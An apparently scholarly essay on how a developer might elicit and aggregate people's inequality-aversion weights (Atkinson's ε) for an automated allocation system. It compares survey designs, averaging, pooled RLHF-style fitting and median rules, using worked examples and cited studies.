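A question that asks whether the government should reduce income differences doesn't state how large the differences are, so respondents rely on their own estimates, which can make their answers misleading. Andreas Kuhn's study of Germany, which Schokkaert and Tarroux describe, used surveys from 1992 and 1999 in which Germans estimated what people in various occupations earned and gave the pay they thought would be just. At every age, East Germans wanted a larger cut in the Gini coefficient than West Germans did, because they believed that actual pay was more unequal. The pay that the two groups considered just was equally unequal, so the larger cut doesn't show that communism left East Germans with a stronger preference for equality.

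For example, suppose two people both want a Gini coefficient of 0.16, the figure for Y. One thinks the current figure is 0.32, as in X, and the other thinks it is 0.24. The first will ask for twice as large a reduction, and a survey that records only the reduction will make that person seem more averse to inequality.

Better information does only a little to bring such people together. Among 1,060 residents of Buenos Aires, those who learned that they were poorer than they had thought asked for more redistribution. But Grimalda and colleagues find that in most experiments of this kind, people correct their beliefs while their demand for redistribution changes little or not at all. This is evidence against the idea that people decide how much redistribution they want by subtracting a target level of inequality from the level they see. Kuhn's comparison is still a good reason to state the starting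 distribution in full.

### Earned and unearned differences

Respondents' choices also depend on how the inequality arose. Ingvild Almås and colleagues had Norwegians and Americans decide how to divide 6 dollars between two workers, one of whom had received all of it. When the money had been assigned at random, about 80 per cent of the Norwegians and 55 per cent of the Americans gave each worker 3 dollars. When the more productive worker had earned it, only 35 per cent of the Norwegians split it equally, and more than 40 per cent left that worker with 4 dollars. The Americans' most common choices in this case were to leave the more productive worker 4 dollars or all 6.

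Redistribution in this version of the experiment cost nothing. An equal split is therefore optimal under Atkinson's function for any ε above 0, and under Kolm's function and the rank-based functions whenever they are averse to inequality. All these functions depend only on the amounts, so no parameter value can describe a person who splits the money equally after a lottery but leaves 4 and 2 after a contest.

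The effect of desert also depends on the method. On Costa-Font and Cowell's agreement scale, people who attributed success entirely to luck scored 0.28 higher for income (about one standard deviation) than people who attributed it entirely to effort. In their choices for an imaginary grandchild, beliefs about luck had no significant effect. Perhaps the general statement about reducing inequality reminded people of the rich and poor they know, while the incomes in an imaginary society came with no account of how people got them.

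Grimalda and colleagues call the effort of the poor the most relevant influence on redistribution in a recent American experiment, but the effect was small. Participants transferred about 4 percentage points less of a rich entrepreneur's money if the recipient worked fewer than six hours a day. Differences between people look larger. They classify 38.7 per cent of respondents as opportunity meritocrats, who want to equalise starting chances; 35.2 per cent as libertarians, who want no redistribution; and 25.6 per cent as egalitarians, who want to equalise outcomes. Fitting one ε to all three groups would treat the first two as people who care little about the poor.

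### What a developer can infer

For money, published values of ε run from about 0.1 to above 3. X and Y tie at 1.25, which is inside that range, so the evidence doesn't settle which to choose. A developer can still run a system at a low and a high value, such as 0.5 and 3, to see which of its decisions depend on ε.

To narrow the range of weights, the developer has to make and defend several choices about the question, starting with which good people judge and how to measure it. The developer also has to decide whether the question describes a transfer or two finished allocations, whether respondents have a place in the distribution, which starting point they see, and what they learn about its causes.

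Suppose the system delivers food, and Ana gets less because she lives far from the depot. Nobody owns the food yet, so asking people to compare allocations fits better than asking them about a tax. The system gets no food itself, which favours asking outside observers who get none either. The question should state how much everyone gets and say that Ana gets less because of distance, not lack of effort. Studies that ask people to compare whole distributions mostly give values above 1, but they concern income, so the developer would need to ask about food.

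A system that cuts some people's benefits to pay for others' takes from identifiable people, so the low values from transfer questions seem more relevant there, though whether they should be is a moral question. Someone who believes in property rights or settled expectations can argue that a loss to Dan matters more than a gain he never received. Someone who judges only by results will call that status quo bias and want the same ε in both cases. Del Campo and colleagues face the same problem in climate policy, and find it highly dubious to use one value at home and another abroad if every person counts equally.

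Of the methods reviewed here, asking outside observers to choose between fully described allocations of the same good comes closest to the judgement such a system needs. But their choices measure a single ε only if they care about amounts alone. If they choose Y when Ana lives far away but X when she has refused to collect her share, the developer must either use their answers only for cases with a similar cause or write a separate rule about causes.

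## Averaging the respondents

Even observers who answer the right question about the right good will hold different values of ε, but the system needs a single objective. The obvious way to get one is to average, which can mean three different procedures. A researcher can take the mean of the respondents' parameters, score each allocation with every respondent's own welfare function and take the mean of the scores, or pool everyone's choices and fit a single function as if one person had made them all.

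Suppose that Eva, Finn and Grace judge how a system should divide a good among Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and get none of it themselves. Each uses Atkinson's function, with ε = 0 for Eva, 1 for Finn and 5 for Grace. Eva and Finn prefer the division X = (1, 2, 5, 6), and Grace prefers Y = (2, 2, 3, 4).

### The mean depends on how people write their answers

The mean ε is 2. At that value, Y scores 2.53 and X scores 2.14, so the system would choose Y, although two of the three respondents prefer X.

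A survey could record the same views by asking how many times more a small gain counts for a person with 1 unit than for a person with 2. Under Atkinson's function the answer is 2^ε, so Eva says 1, Finn 2 and Grace 32. Their mean of 11.7 corresponds to an ε of 3.54. If the survey instead asked what a gain for the person with 2 units is worth as a fraction of the same gain for the person with 1, the answers would be 1, 0.5 and 0.03. Their mean of 0.51 corresponds to an ε of 0.97, which selects X.

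| What the researcher averages | Eva | Finn | Grace | Mean | Implied ε | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε itself | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Y |
| Weight at 1 unit relative to 2 units | 1 | 2 | 32 | 11.7 | 3.54 | Y |
| Weight at 2 units relative to 1 unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 | X |
| Acceptable loss, from a person with 2 to one with 1 | 0% | 50% | 97% | 49% | 0.97 | X |
| Acceptable loss, from a person with 5 to one with 1 | 0% | 80% | 99.97% | 60% | 0.57 | X |

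Each row shows the same answers written in a different way. An average moves toward whoever is far from the others, and who that is depends on how the answers are written. Grace is 30 away from Finn in the second row but only 0.47 away in the third. The median doesn't have this problem, because Finn is in the middle of every row.

The mean ε in the first row is less arbitrary than the other averages because it is 2 whichever pair of people the survey describes and whichever of them comes first. Averaging ε is the same as taking the geometric mean of the weight ratios (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 32 is 4, or 2²). But this is not a reason for Grace's 5 to prevail over two people who disagree with her.

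### Averaging the scores

Instead of averaging parameters, the researcher can evaluate each allocation by each respondent's standards and average the results. The equally distributed equivalents of X are 3.50 for Eva, 2.78 for Finn and 1.39 for Grace, and those of Y are 2.75, 2.63 and 2.31. The averages are nearly tied, at 2.558 for X and 2.563 for Y. Under Eva's standards, Y is worse than X by 0.75 units per person, and under Finn's it is worse by 0.15, but under Grace's it is better by 0.91.

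This method takes into account how strongly people hold their views, whereas a vote would count Finn's slight preference for X as much as Grace's strong one for Y. But comparing Finn's 0.15 with Grace's 0.91 requires one unit of equally distributed equivalent to matter as much in one respondent's judgement as in another's. This raises the problem of interpersonal comparability again, now between respondents.

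Other scales give other results. Suppose the researcher adds up the raw contributions in Atkinson's formula, x^(1−ε)/(1−ε). X then leads by 3 for Eva and 0.22 for Finn, Y leads by 0.23 for Grace, and X wins. If the software counts in crates of 2 units, the leads become 1.5, 0.22 and 3.69, and Y wins. Changing the unit leaves each respondent's ranking the same but reverses the combined ranking, because it narrows the gap between Eva's scores and widens the gap between Grace's. Equally distributed equivalents avoid this because they all halve together. A third researcher might rescale each person's scores so that their favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite 0. With only two options this is a vote, which X wins.

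Taking the plain mean of the scores is another choice. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) treat the mean of voters' utilities as the member of the power-mean family with no aversion to inequality. A designer could apply another member, such as the geometric mean, to the respondents' scores. The geometric mean favours Y by 2.56 to 2.38 because it gives more weight to Grace's low score for X.

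*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) averages people's weights for a system that allocates donor hearts. Twenty-six people from academic communities each compared about 40 pairs of overall outcomes, which differed in six respects, including years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm inferred each person's weights for the six, scaled to add up to 1. The average weight was 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for each of the other four. In a simulation with data from 2019, a policy trained on these averages scored 95 per cent as high as a planner with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US rules.

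The score here is a weighted sum, so averaging the respondents' weights gives the same result as averaging their scores. With Atkinson's function the results differ, because ε is an exponent. Even with a weighted sum, the average depends on how the weights are scaled. Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm also works with weights whose squares add up to 1, which describe the same preferences. If one person cares only about the first of two objectives and another cares about both equally, averaging weights that add up to 1 gives a split of 75 to 25, while averaging weights whose squares add up to 1 gives 71 to 29.

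An average can also fail to match any respondent's view. The mean weight on transplants for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. We would get roughly these figures if 7 of the 26 respondents gave this objective a weight of 0.37 and the other 19 gave it zero.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up people's scores is Harsanyi's, published in 1955. His proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors supplied correct ones. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out three premises. The first is that each individual evaluates risky prospects by expected utility, which means that we can give every outcome a number such that one prospect is better for that person than another exactly when its probability-weighted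 average is higher. The second is that the moral ranking of prospects also follows expected utility. The third, called ex-ante Pareto, is that if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

These premises imply that the moral ranking maximises a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. A simplified version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's argument shows why. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ana and Ben both get a meal or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them gets a meal. Each person has an even chance of a meal in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them, and by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Since the moral ranking follows expected utility, the average value of "both" and "neither" must equal the average value of "only Ana"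 and "only Ben". If we set the value of "neither" to 0, the value of feeding both is the value of feeding only Ana plus the value of feeding only Ben.

Many people will object at the first step. The first lottery always ends in equality and the second never does, so someone who dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to prefer the first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists who accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for risky prospects. Others, following Peter Diamond, deny that the moral ranking has to follow expected utility. They think tossing a coin for a single meal is fairer than handing it to Ana.

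The theorem also doesn't fix the weights. If we double all of Ana's utility numbers and halve her weight, the weighted sum stays the same, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody chooses the units. Sen made the related objection that the weights cannot be determined independently of the utility functions they multiply, which *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) counts among the main objections.

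Sen and Weymark also argued that utility numbers derived from gambles may not measure wellbeing. If Ana and Ben are both cautious and their utility numbers are the square roots of their wellbeing, Harsanyi's sum is Atkinson's function of wellbeing with an ε of 0.5. Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*.

### Adding up moral judgements

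Harsanyi's theorem is about what is good for Ana and Ben. Eva, Finn and Grace receive nothing, and their scores are opinions about other people's shares. But the mathematics works for any inputs that follow expected utility. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025), for example, applies it to competing standards for judging an algorithm and concludes that an overall standard should be a weighted sum of them. Likewise, if the three observers and the system all rank lotteries over allocations by expected utility, and the system respects every unanimous view, the system must maximise a weighted sum of the observers' scores.

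The first of these premises needs evidence that researchers rarely collect in surveys. Grace's equally distributed equivalents and their squares put all guaranteed allocations in the same order but rank lotteries differently, and the theorem applies only to the version that matches her choices between lotteries. A researcher could identify that version by asking her to compare X for certain with a lottery that gives either Y or 1 unit each, and to say what chance of Y would make the two equally good. If her equally distributed equivalents are the right version, she will answer about 30 per cent. Asking everyone this question would show the shape of each person's scores but not how to compare one person's scores with another's.

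Respecting unanimity is plausible for moral judgements too, since a developer would need a very good reason to override a view that every respondent shared. The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum. But the principle has to cover cases where some respondents are indifferent. If it applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option, a weighted sum no longer follows, according to a result by Weymark cited in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*.

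The meaning of the sum changes most. When we add up welfare, a large number means that somebody gains a lot. Grace's 0.91 instead measures how far X falls short of Y by her standards. If the system chooses X, Ana has less, and Grace is no poorer. It isn't obvious that a moral view deserves more influence because it implies a larger gap. One reasonable argument for averaging scores is that a fair compromise should avoid what any party finds appalling, but that argument comes from an idea of compromise, not from Harsanyi.

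Harsanyi did not need to average opinions about distribution. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that he and Rawls both assumed all rational people would agree on the rule for combining people's interests, although the two disagreed about which rule. The survey respondents do not agree on a rule.

### Extreme answers and exaggeration

The statistician Francis Galton argued against using the average in a 1907 paper, "One Vote, One Value". One of his examples, given in Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, is a jury that has to set damages. Galton wrote that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*).

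If Grace's ε were 50 instead of 5, the mean would be 17. If she gave absolute priority to the worst-off, there would be no finite mean. This is a practical problem because almost a third of the participants in the British health-budget experiment had an ε above 15, so the mean would depend on where the researchers capped the estimates. Extreme values raised the mean less in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, where it was only somewhat above the median.

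Averaging scores limits the influence of extreme views. If Grace switches to maximin, X is worth 1 to her and Y is worth 2, so her preference for Y grows only from 0.91 to 1.00. Some people would call this a fault, since someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off thinks no gain for the others could make up for Ana's loss.

Respondents who know how the developer will use their answers also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 99 people have an ε of 0 and Grace is the hundredth. If she answers truthfully, the mean is 0.05, but she can get Y by reporting any value above 125. Respondents can manipulate the average of scores too. If Finn pretends to share Eva's view, X wins by 2.80 to 2.60, and Grace can't reverse this even by claiming to favour maximin. Existing surveys avoided this problem because the answers had no consequences, which would not be true of a survey that sets a real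 system's objective.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how much a group can gain by misreporting, according to the group's share of the population. The rule that does this perfectly picks one respondent at random and follows that person's first choice. Under this rule, the system would choose X two times out of three, and Finn would gain nothing by exaggerating. A system that makes many deliveries could apply the rule across them, but in a single decision it leaves the outcome to chance.

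### Pooling everybody's choices

Developers of language models mostly skip both kinds of averaging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that developers usually fit the reward model on the assumption that all these people have the same preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) says that when their preferences differ, the developer is training for a "mythical" representative user.

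Suppose Eva, Finn and Grace each choose between X and Y many times and make mistakes according to the standard model of such choices, with a consistency number of 5. Eva then picks X 98 per cent of the time, Finn 68 per cent and Grace 1 per cent. Together they pick X 56 per cent of the time, so a model of the pooled choices ranks X above Y, even though the average of their scores slightly favoured Y. If they never made mistakes, X would get two-thirds of the choices, as in a vote. The more randomly people answer, the closer pooling comes to the average of the scores, because how often they make mistakes shows how strong their preferences are.

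Fitting one pooled model to everyone's choices can lead to bad decisions when a minority cares much more than the majority. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70 per cent of people slightly prefer a new option and 30 per cent strongly dislike it. If each person in the majority gains 1 unit of utility from the option and each person in the minority loses 10, it lowers average utility by 2.3. But people choose it in about 51 per cent of comparisons, so the pooled model recommends it, and would do so even if the minority's loss were a thousand times larger. The paper also shows that, when the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the pooled model gives more weight to the utilities of people whose choices are more variable. For one pair of options, someone who chooses at random gets about 25 times the weight of someone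 who makes the same choice 99 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Direct preference optimisation is a common alternative to RLHF that trains the model without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that it ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Borda count. In one of their examples, half the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. Direct preference optimisation also ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2 per cent of the responses in the data, but at 4 per cent it ranks the first response highest. This happens even with unlimited comparisons.

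In another example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda count picks the medium summary, which has the lowest average value. Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric car.

Shirali and colleagues argue for targeting the average. They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine groups' learned rewards that gives a stable ranking, because each group's rewards include an unknown constant. This argument is about what choice data can support, not a moral case for the average, and it doesn't apply to amounts of food.

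Anonymous choices don't reveal respondents' average utility. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by distortion, the ratio of the highest average utility a method could have reached to the average it does reach. If utilities range from 0 to 1, each person makes one comparison and the consistency number is 10, then for any method there is some population in which the best possible average is about five times the one it reaches. Standard RLHF's worst case is at least twice as bad, and much worse still when developers also keep the model close to its original version, as they normally do. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in direct comparisons, has the best possible worst-case guarantee.

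These are worst cases, and averaging may work better for ordinary populations. Armstrong and Mattei cite proofs that the Borda count maximises expected average utility when people's utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution. Experiments so far rely on simulated people. Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 Americans, based on their survey answers, and compare responses to users' requests. The standard pooled model disagreed with the simulated population's average on about 13 per cent of pairs. Their method, which learns which response most people choose instead of how often they choose it, cut this to under 8 per cent. It is guaranteed to recover the average ranking only if views are spread symmetrically around the mean. Eva, Finn and Grace's views are not, and the method would pick X for them, as a vote does.

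In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled model predicted 46.9 per cent of choices correctly, and separate models for three clusters predicted 67.9 per cent. The comparison makes the separate models look better than they are, because the pooled model did worse than a coin toss. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that models should adapt to each user. This is sensible for the length of a summary, but Eva can't have X while Grace has Y, because there is only one delivery to divide.

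Another distortion arises before anyone combines the answers. Developers often buy human judgements for only some comparisons and use an AI model to predict the rest, and the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) decide whose judgements to buy by applying an Atkinson-like function to how accurately the data represent each person. In one setting, with the equivalent of ε = 6 and double weight for a chosen group, buying a fifth of the judgements closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between training only on AI predictions and training only on human judgements.

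For inequality weights, the simplest remedy is to record who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues find that even pairing each choice with one other choice by the same person allows a first correction towards the average. The French income survey and the British health-budget experiment both collected enough answers from each participant to estimate that person's parameter separately, and pooling the answers would discard that information.

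## Taking the median respondent

Researchers who estimate inequality weights usually report the median. Eva, Finn and Grace have ε values of 0, 1 and 5, so Finn is the median respondent. A system that uses Finn's value chooses X = (1, 2, 5, 6), while one that uses the mean, 2, chooses Y = (2, 2, 3, 4).

The main argument for the median is democratic. Suppose people's judgements differ only in ε, and each person likes a value less the further it lies from their own in either direction. The median value then beats any other in a majority vote where everybody has one vote. If somebody proposes 2 instead of Finn's 1, Eva and Finn vote against it, and if somebody proposes 0.5, Finn and Grace do. In a larger group, the median respondent and everyone on the opposite side of the median from the rival value always make up a majority.

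Duncan Black proved this result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. Its central condition, set out by Weymark (2011) in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one best value and finds values worse and worse on either side of it. The condition doesn't determine how a person compares values on opposite sides, so Finn may prefer 3 to 0.5 or the reverse.

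Layard and Oparina had this result in mind when they treated the median voter's view as decisive. In *What is the public's social welfare function?* they also say they focus on medians "for ethical and political reasons".

### Rescaling and exaggeration

One advantage of the median over the mean is that the same respondent stays in the middle however a survey records the answers, because their order doesn't change. In the averaging example, that respondent is Finn. With an even number of respondents, the midpoint of the two middle values still depends somewhat on the scale, but in a survey of hundreds those values are usually close together.

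Respondents also gain nothing by exaggerating if their preferences are single-peaked. Grace can report 5, 50 or absolute priority for the worst-off, and the median is still 1. She can move it only by reporting a value below 1, which takes the system further from her view.

A theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that if people may rank three or more options in any order, the only voting rules that nobody can manipulate are dictatorships and rules that ignore all but two of the options. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, the economist Hervé Moulin (1980) considered people with single-peaked preferences who report only their best value. He proved that every rule that nobody can manipulate, that treats respondents alike and that never picks one value when everybody prefers another is a median of the reports and some fixed ballots. The designer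 chooses these ballots in advance, and there must be fewer of them than respondents.

Many rules therefore resist exaggeration as well as the ordinary median does. If the designer adds two fixed ballots at 3 to the reports of Eva, Finn and Grace, the five values are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the system uses the median, 3. With 100 respondents, adding 25 fixed ballots at 0 and 74 at infinity makes the median the 75th-lowest report. Since both rules resist manipulation equally well, only the appeal to majority rule gives a developer a reason to use the 50th percentile instead of the 75th.

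### When a majority rejects the median's choice

People affected by a system, or judging it, care about the value of ε mainly because it affects the system's choices. Suppose the system must choose between A = (2, 16, 18) and B = (4, 5, 28) for three recipients. The table gives the equally distributed equivalents.

| Respondent | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva (ε = 0) | 12.00 | 12.33 | B |
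| Finn (ε = 1) | 8.32 | 8.24 | A |
| Grace (ε = 5) | 2.63 | 4.83 | B |

Eva prefers B because its total is larger, and Grace prefers it because the poorest person has 4 instead of 2. Finn prefers A because the middle person is much better off under it. A system that uses the median ε chooses A, although two of the three respondents prefer B.

The theorem doesn't apply here because its condition isn't met. A system with an ε of 5 would choose B, so for this decision Eva would rather have Grace's value than Finn's, although Finn's is closer to her own. The protection against lying fails too, because if Eva claims an ε of 5, the median becomes 5 and she gets the larger total she wanted.

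The problem arises because A is better only when ε is between about 0.2 and 1.07. Atkinson's function can reverse its ranking of two allocations more than once as ε rises, which also happened with (3, 3, 12) and (2, 7, 8) in the discussion of choice experiments. Rank weights don't avoid the problem, since under the Donaldson–Weymark function B is better at δ = 1, A at δ = 2 and B again at δ = 5.

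To check for this without knowing anybody's ε, a designer can remove any amounts that the two allocations share, sort the rest into one ascending list, and count how often the list switches from one allocation to the other. By a version of Descartes' rule of signs, the number of times Atkinson's ranking can reverse is at most the number of switches minus one. For X and Y the list is 1 (X), 2, 3, 4 (Y), 5, 6 (X), which has two switches, so the ranking reverses at most once. For A and B it is 2 (A), 4, 5 (B), 16, 18 (A), 28 (B), which has three switches, so the ranking can reverse up to twice. The risky cases are those where one allocation is better for the people at the top and bottom and the other is better for the people in between.

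Whenever a ranking reverses only once as ε rises, the people who prefer each option fall on either side of one value of ε, so the median respondent agrees with the majority. This covers every choice between allocations for just two people, and roughly describes what happens when a system can divide a budget freely. In the earlier health-budget example, each rise in ε lowered the total and raised the years of the person with the fewest, so someone in Eva's position loses a little more with every step away from 0. The median is better justified when a system can divide a budget this way than when it must pick from a short menu of delivery plans.

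A designer could also make the condition hold by choosing a different family of functions. Suppose the system scores each allocation by giving weight s to its lowest amount and 1 − s to its average. The difference between two allocations' scores is then linear in s and can change sign only once, so the respondent with the median s always sides with the majority. But this works by excluding people like Finn, because no value of s produces a preference for A when B has both the higher average and the higher minimum.

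### Voting in circles

The median rule assumes that judgements differ in only one respect. Suppose three judges compare three allocations for three recipients. The first judge cares only about the total, the second only about the lowest amount, and the third only about the middle amount.

| Allocation | Total | Lowest | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8, 20) | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| (6, 6, 12) | 24 | 6 | 6 |
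| (4, 9, 9) | 22 | 4 | 9 |

Two of the three judges prefer (2, 8, 20) to (6, 6, 12), because its total and middle amounts are higher. Two prefer (6, 6, 12) to (4, 9, 9), because its total and lowest amounts are higher. Two prefer (4, 9, 9) to (2, 8, 20), because its lowest and middle amounts are higher. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no allocation beats both of the others and there is no median.

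Each of the three allocations is some judge's last choice, so they can't be placed on a line that gives every judge single-peaked preferences. Any line puts one allocation between the other two, and a judge with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last.

Respondents who fit Atkinson's function perfectly can also produce a circle, so the problem doesn't depend on including a judge who looks only at the middle amount, a view few people hold. Suppose three respondents rank (2, 10, 19), (5, 5, 15) and (4, 10, 10). Eva compares the totals, 31, 25 and 24, so she ranks them in the order listed. Finn compares the products, 380, 375 and 400, so he puts (4, 10, 10) first, then (2, 10, 19), then (5, 5, 15). Grace puts (5, 5, 15) first, then (4, 10, 10), then (2, 10, 19). By two votes to one, the group prefers (2, 10, 19) to (5, 5, 15), (5, 5, 15) to (4, 10, 10), and (4, 10, 10) to (2,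 10, 19).

If the system uses Finn's ε, it picks (4, 10, 10), though a majority would rather have (5, 5, 15). But a majority would object to any other choice as well, and Finn's ranking is at least consistent. The median is a defensible way to break the cycle, but its choice isn't what the majority wants, because every option loses a majority vote to some other option.

When views differ in several respects, the argument for choosing a central respondent may favour the mean rather than the median. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's result doesn't extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. They prove that, under certain conditions on how voters' preferences are spread, no rival can win 64 per cent of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. A society that required a majority of that size for any change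 would therefore keep that favourite. Their result applies to large electorates that meet these conditions, so it doesn't cover a panel of three.

### A median that belongs to nobody

Many researchers estimate a list of weights instead of one parameter, then take the median of each weight separately. This can go wrong with the same three judges, whose weights, from poorest to richest recipient, are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Taking the median for each recipient gives (1/3, 1/3, 0).

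These weights match none of the judges' and don't add up to 1. Rescaling them to (1/2, 1/2, 0) fixes the sum, but the system still gives the richest person no weight and the other two equal weight, which no judge proposed.

The median also stops being independent of the scale used to record the weights. Suppose the researcher records cumulative weights, meaning the weight on the poorest person and then the combined weight on the poorest two. The judges' figures are (1/3, 2/3), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The medians are 1/3 and 1, which imply weights of (1/3, 2/3, 0). The middle person now counts twice as much as the poorest, although the judges' views have not changed.

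In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) address the same problem in participatory budgeting, where residents each propose how to split a city's money and the medians for each project generally don't add up to the budget. They add fixed ballots to every project and raise them all until the medians sum to 1. They prove that nobody can bring the result closer to their own proposal by lying, if people measure closeness by adding up the differences on each item. In the version they recommend for fairness, the fixed ballots stay evenly spaced as they rise. For the three judges, this version gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is the plain sum. One judge does hold that view, but the system would now choose (2, 8, 20), whereas it would choose (4, 9, 9) under either set of median weights.

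*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) gives a theoretical defence of taking medians one number at a time. It assumes that people rank points by straight-line distance from their own favourite, and it compares rules by the total distance from the chosen point to everyone's favourite. Among rules that resist manipulation and treat people alike, the coordinate-by-coordinate median has the smallest worst-case ratio of this total to the minimum possible, for any number of dimensions and any group of at least three people. Together with earlier work, this implies that the median's total distance is at most about 1.55 times the minimum.

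The assumption about distance is the weak point for inequality weights. Two sets of weights can be close together and still lead to opposite choices, while distant sets can lead to the same choice, as when Eva and Grace agreed about B. Somebody must also choose the axes along which to take the medians, and the cumulative weights show that this choice matters.

Some of the empirical medians in this literature are composites of this kind. Aymeric and Magdalou estimated French respondents' weights point by point along a curve, and called the close match between the median and the Gini surprising. The example of the three judges makes the match less surprising, because medians of separate points can form an orderly curve even when few individual curves are orderly, as was the case in France. The "median individual" who agrees with the Gini may not match anyone in the sample. The match is therefore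 good evidence of where opinion is centred, but it does little to show that people think in the way the Gini assumes.

Layard and Oparina also took the median rating for each step on the life-satisfaction scale separately, and they did not estimate ε for each respondent, so 0.48 is not the ε of a particular median respondent. This may matter little in their data, because the mean rating is within 7 points of the median at every step.

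The way respondents were combined did matter when they compared their results with Cooper and colleagues' gambles. They report that if moving somebody from 2 to 4 is worth 100, the pooled median response to the gambles makes a move from 8 to 10 worth about 2. Two other ways of combining respondents gave 7.4 and 12.8, and the second method corrected for people's overestimation of small probabilities. Depending on the method, a designer who took "the typical view" from that survey could get weights that differ by a factor of six.

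### Which family, and how far away the others are

Rewriting ε on another scale does not change who the median respondent is, but replacing Atkinson's function with another can change the system's choices. For example, the median answers to the Dutch health survey favour Y under Atkinson's function and X under Donaldson and Weymark's. A system that follows the median respondent therefore also depends on a researcher's choice of function, in which the public had no say.

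The median also reflects only which option each respondent prefers, not how strongly. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents have an ε of 1, and the other 49 have an ε of 1.3 and slightly prefer Y. The system chooses X. It still chooses X if the 49 instead give absolute priority to the worst-off and regard X as half as good as Y. Averaging all respondents' equally distributed equivalents gives X in the first case and Y in the second, where Y averages 2.32 and X averages 1.91.

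In a starker example from Freeman and colleagues, a hundred voters want all the money to go to one project and ninety-nine want it all to go to another. The budget that minimises total disagreement gives everything to the first project. Likewise, if a hundred respondents count only the total and ninety-nine count only the worst-off, the median gives the worst-off no priority.

Defenders of the median can fairly reply that votes work the same way, and that ignoring distance makes exaggeration pointless. A rule that responded to how far away Grace is would give her a reason to overstate that distance. But elections recur, and coalitions shift from one issue to the next. A number fixed in an objective settles thousands of decisions in the same direction, so the same 49 people can lose every time.

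The median can also be unstable. Extreme answers have little effect on it, but in a divided group one person's answer can change it greatly. If 51 respondents have an ε of 5 and 50 have an ε of 0, the median is 5. If one of the 51 changes to 0, the median drops to 0, while the mean falls by only 0.05. The polarised American health survey came close to this.

A large block of poor answers on one side also moves the median. In Layard and Oparina's survey, the 21 per cent of respondents who were confused formed such a block. If the 21 lowest of 100 answers come from confused people, removing them moves the median to what had been the 61st-lowest answer. Men and women also differed, at 0.49 and 0.38, so the median depends on who answers.

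### Medians in AI feedback

Some computer scientists have built the median into the training of AI systems, chiefly to resist manipulation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods can be manipulated. In its example, one labeler disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody else. In the worst case, this makes the trained model almost worthless as measured by average welfare, even though every other labeler is honest.

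They prove that if k labelers may have any preferences of the kind studied, a method that nobody can manipulate reaches, in the worst case, no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one person or consider only two options. Both kinds of method must sometimes do very badly by everybody else.

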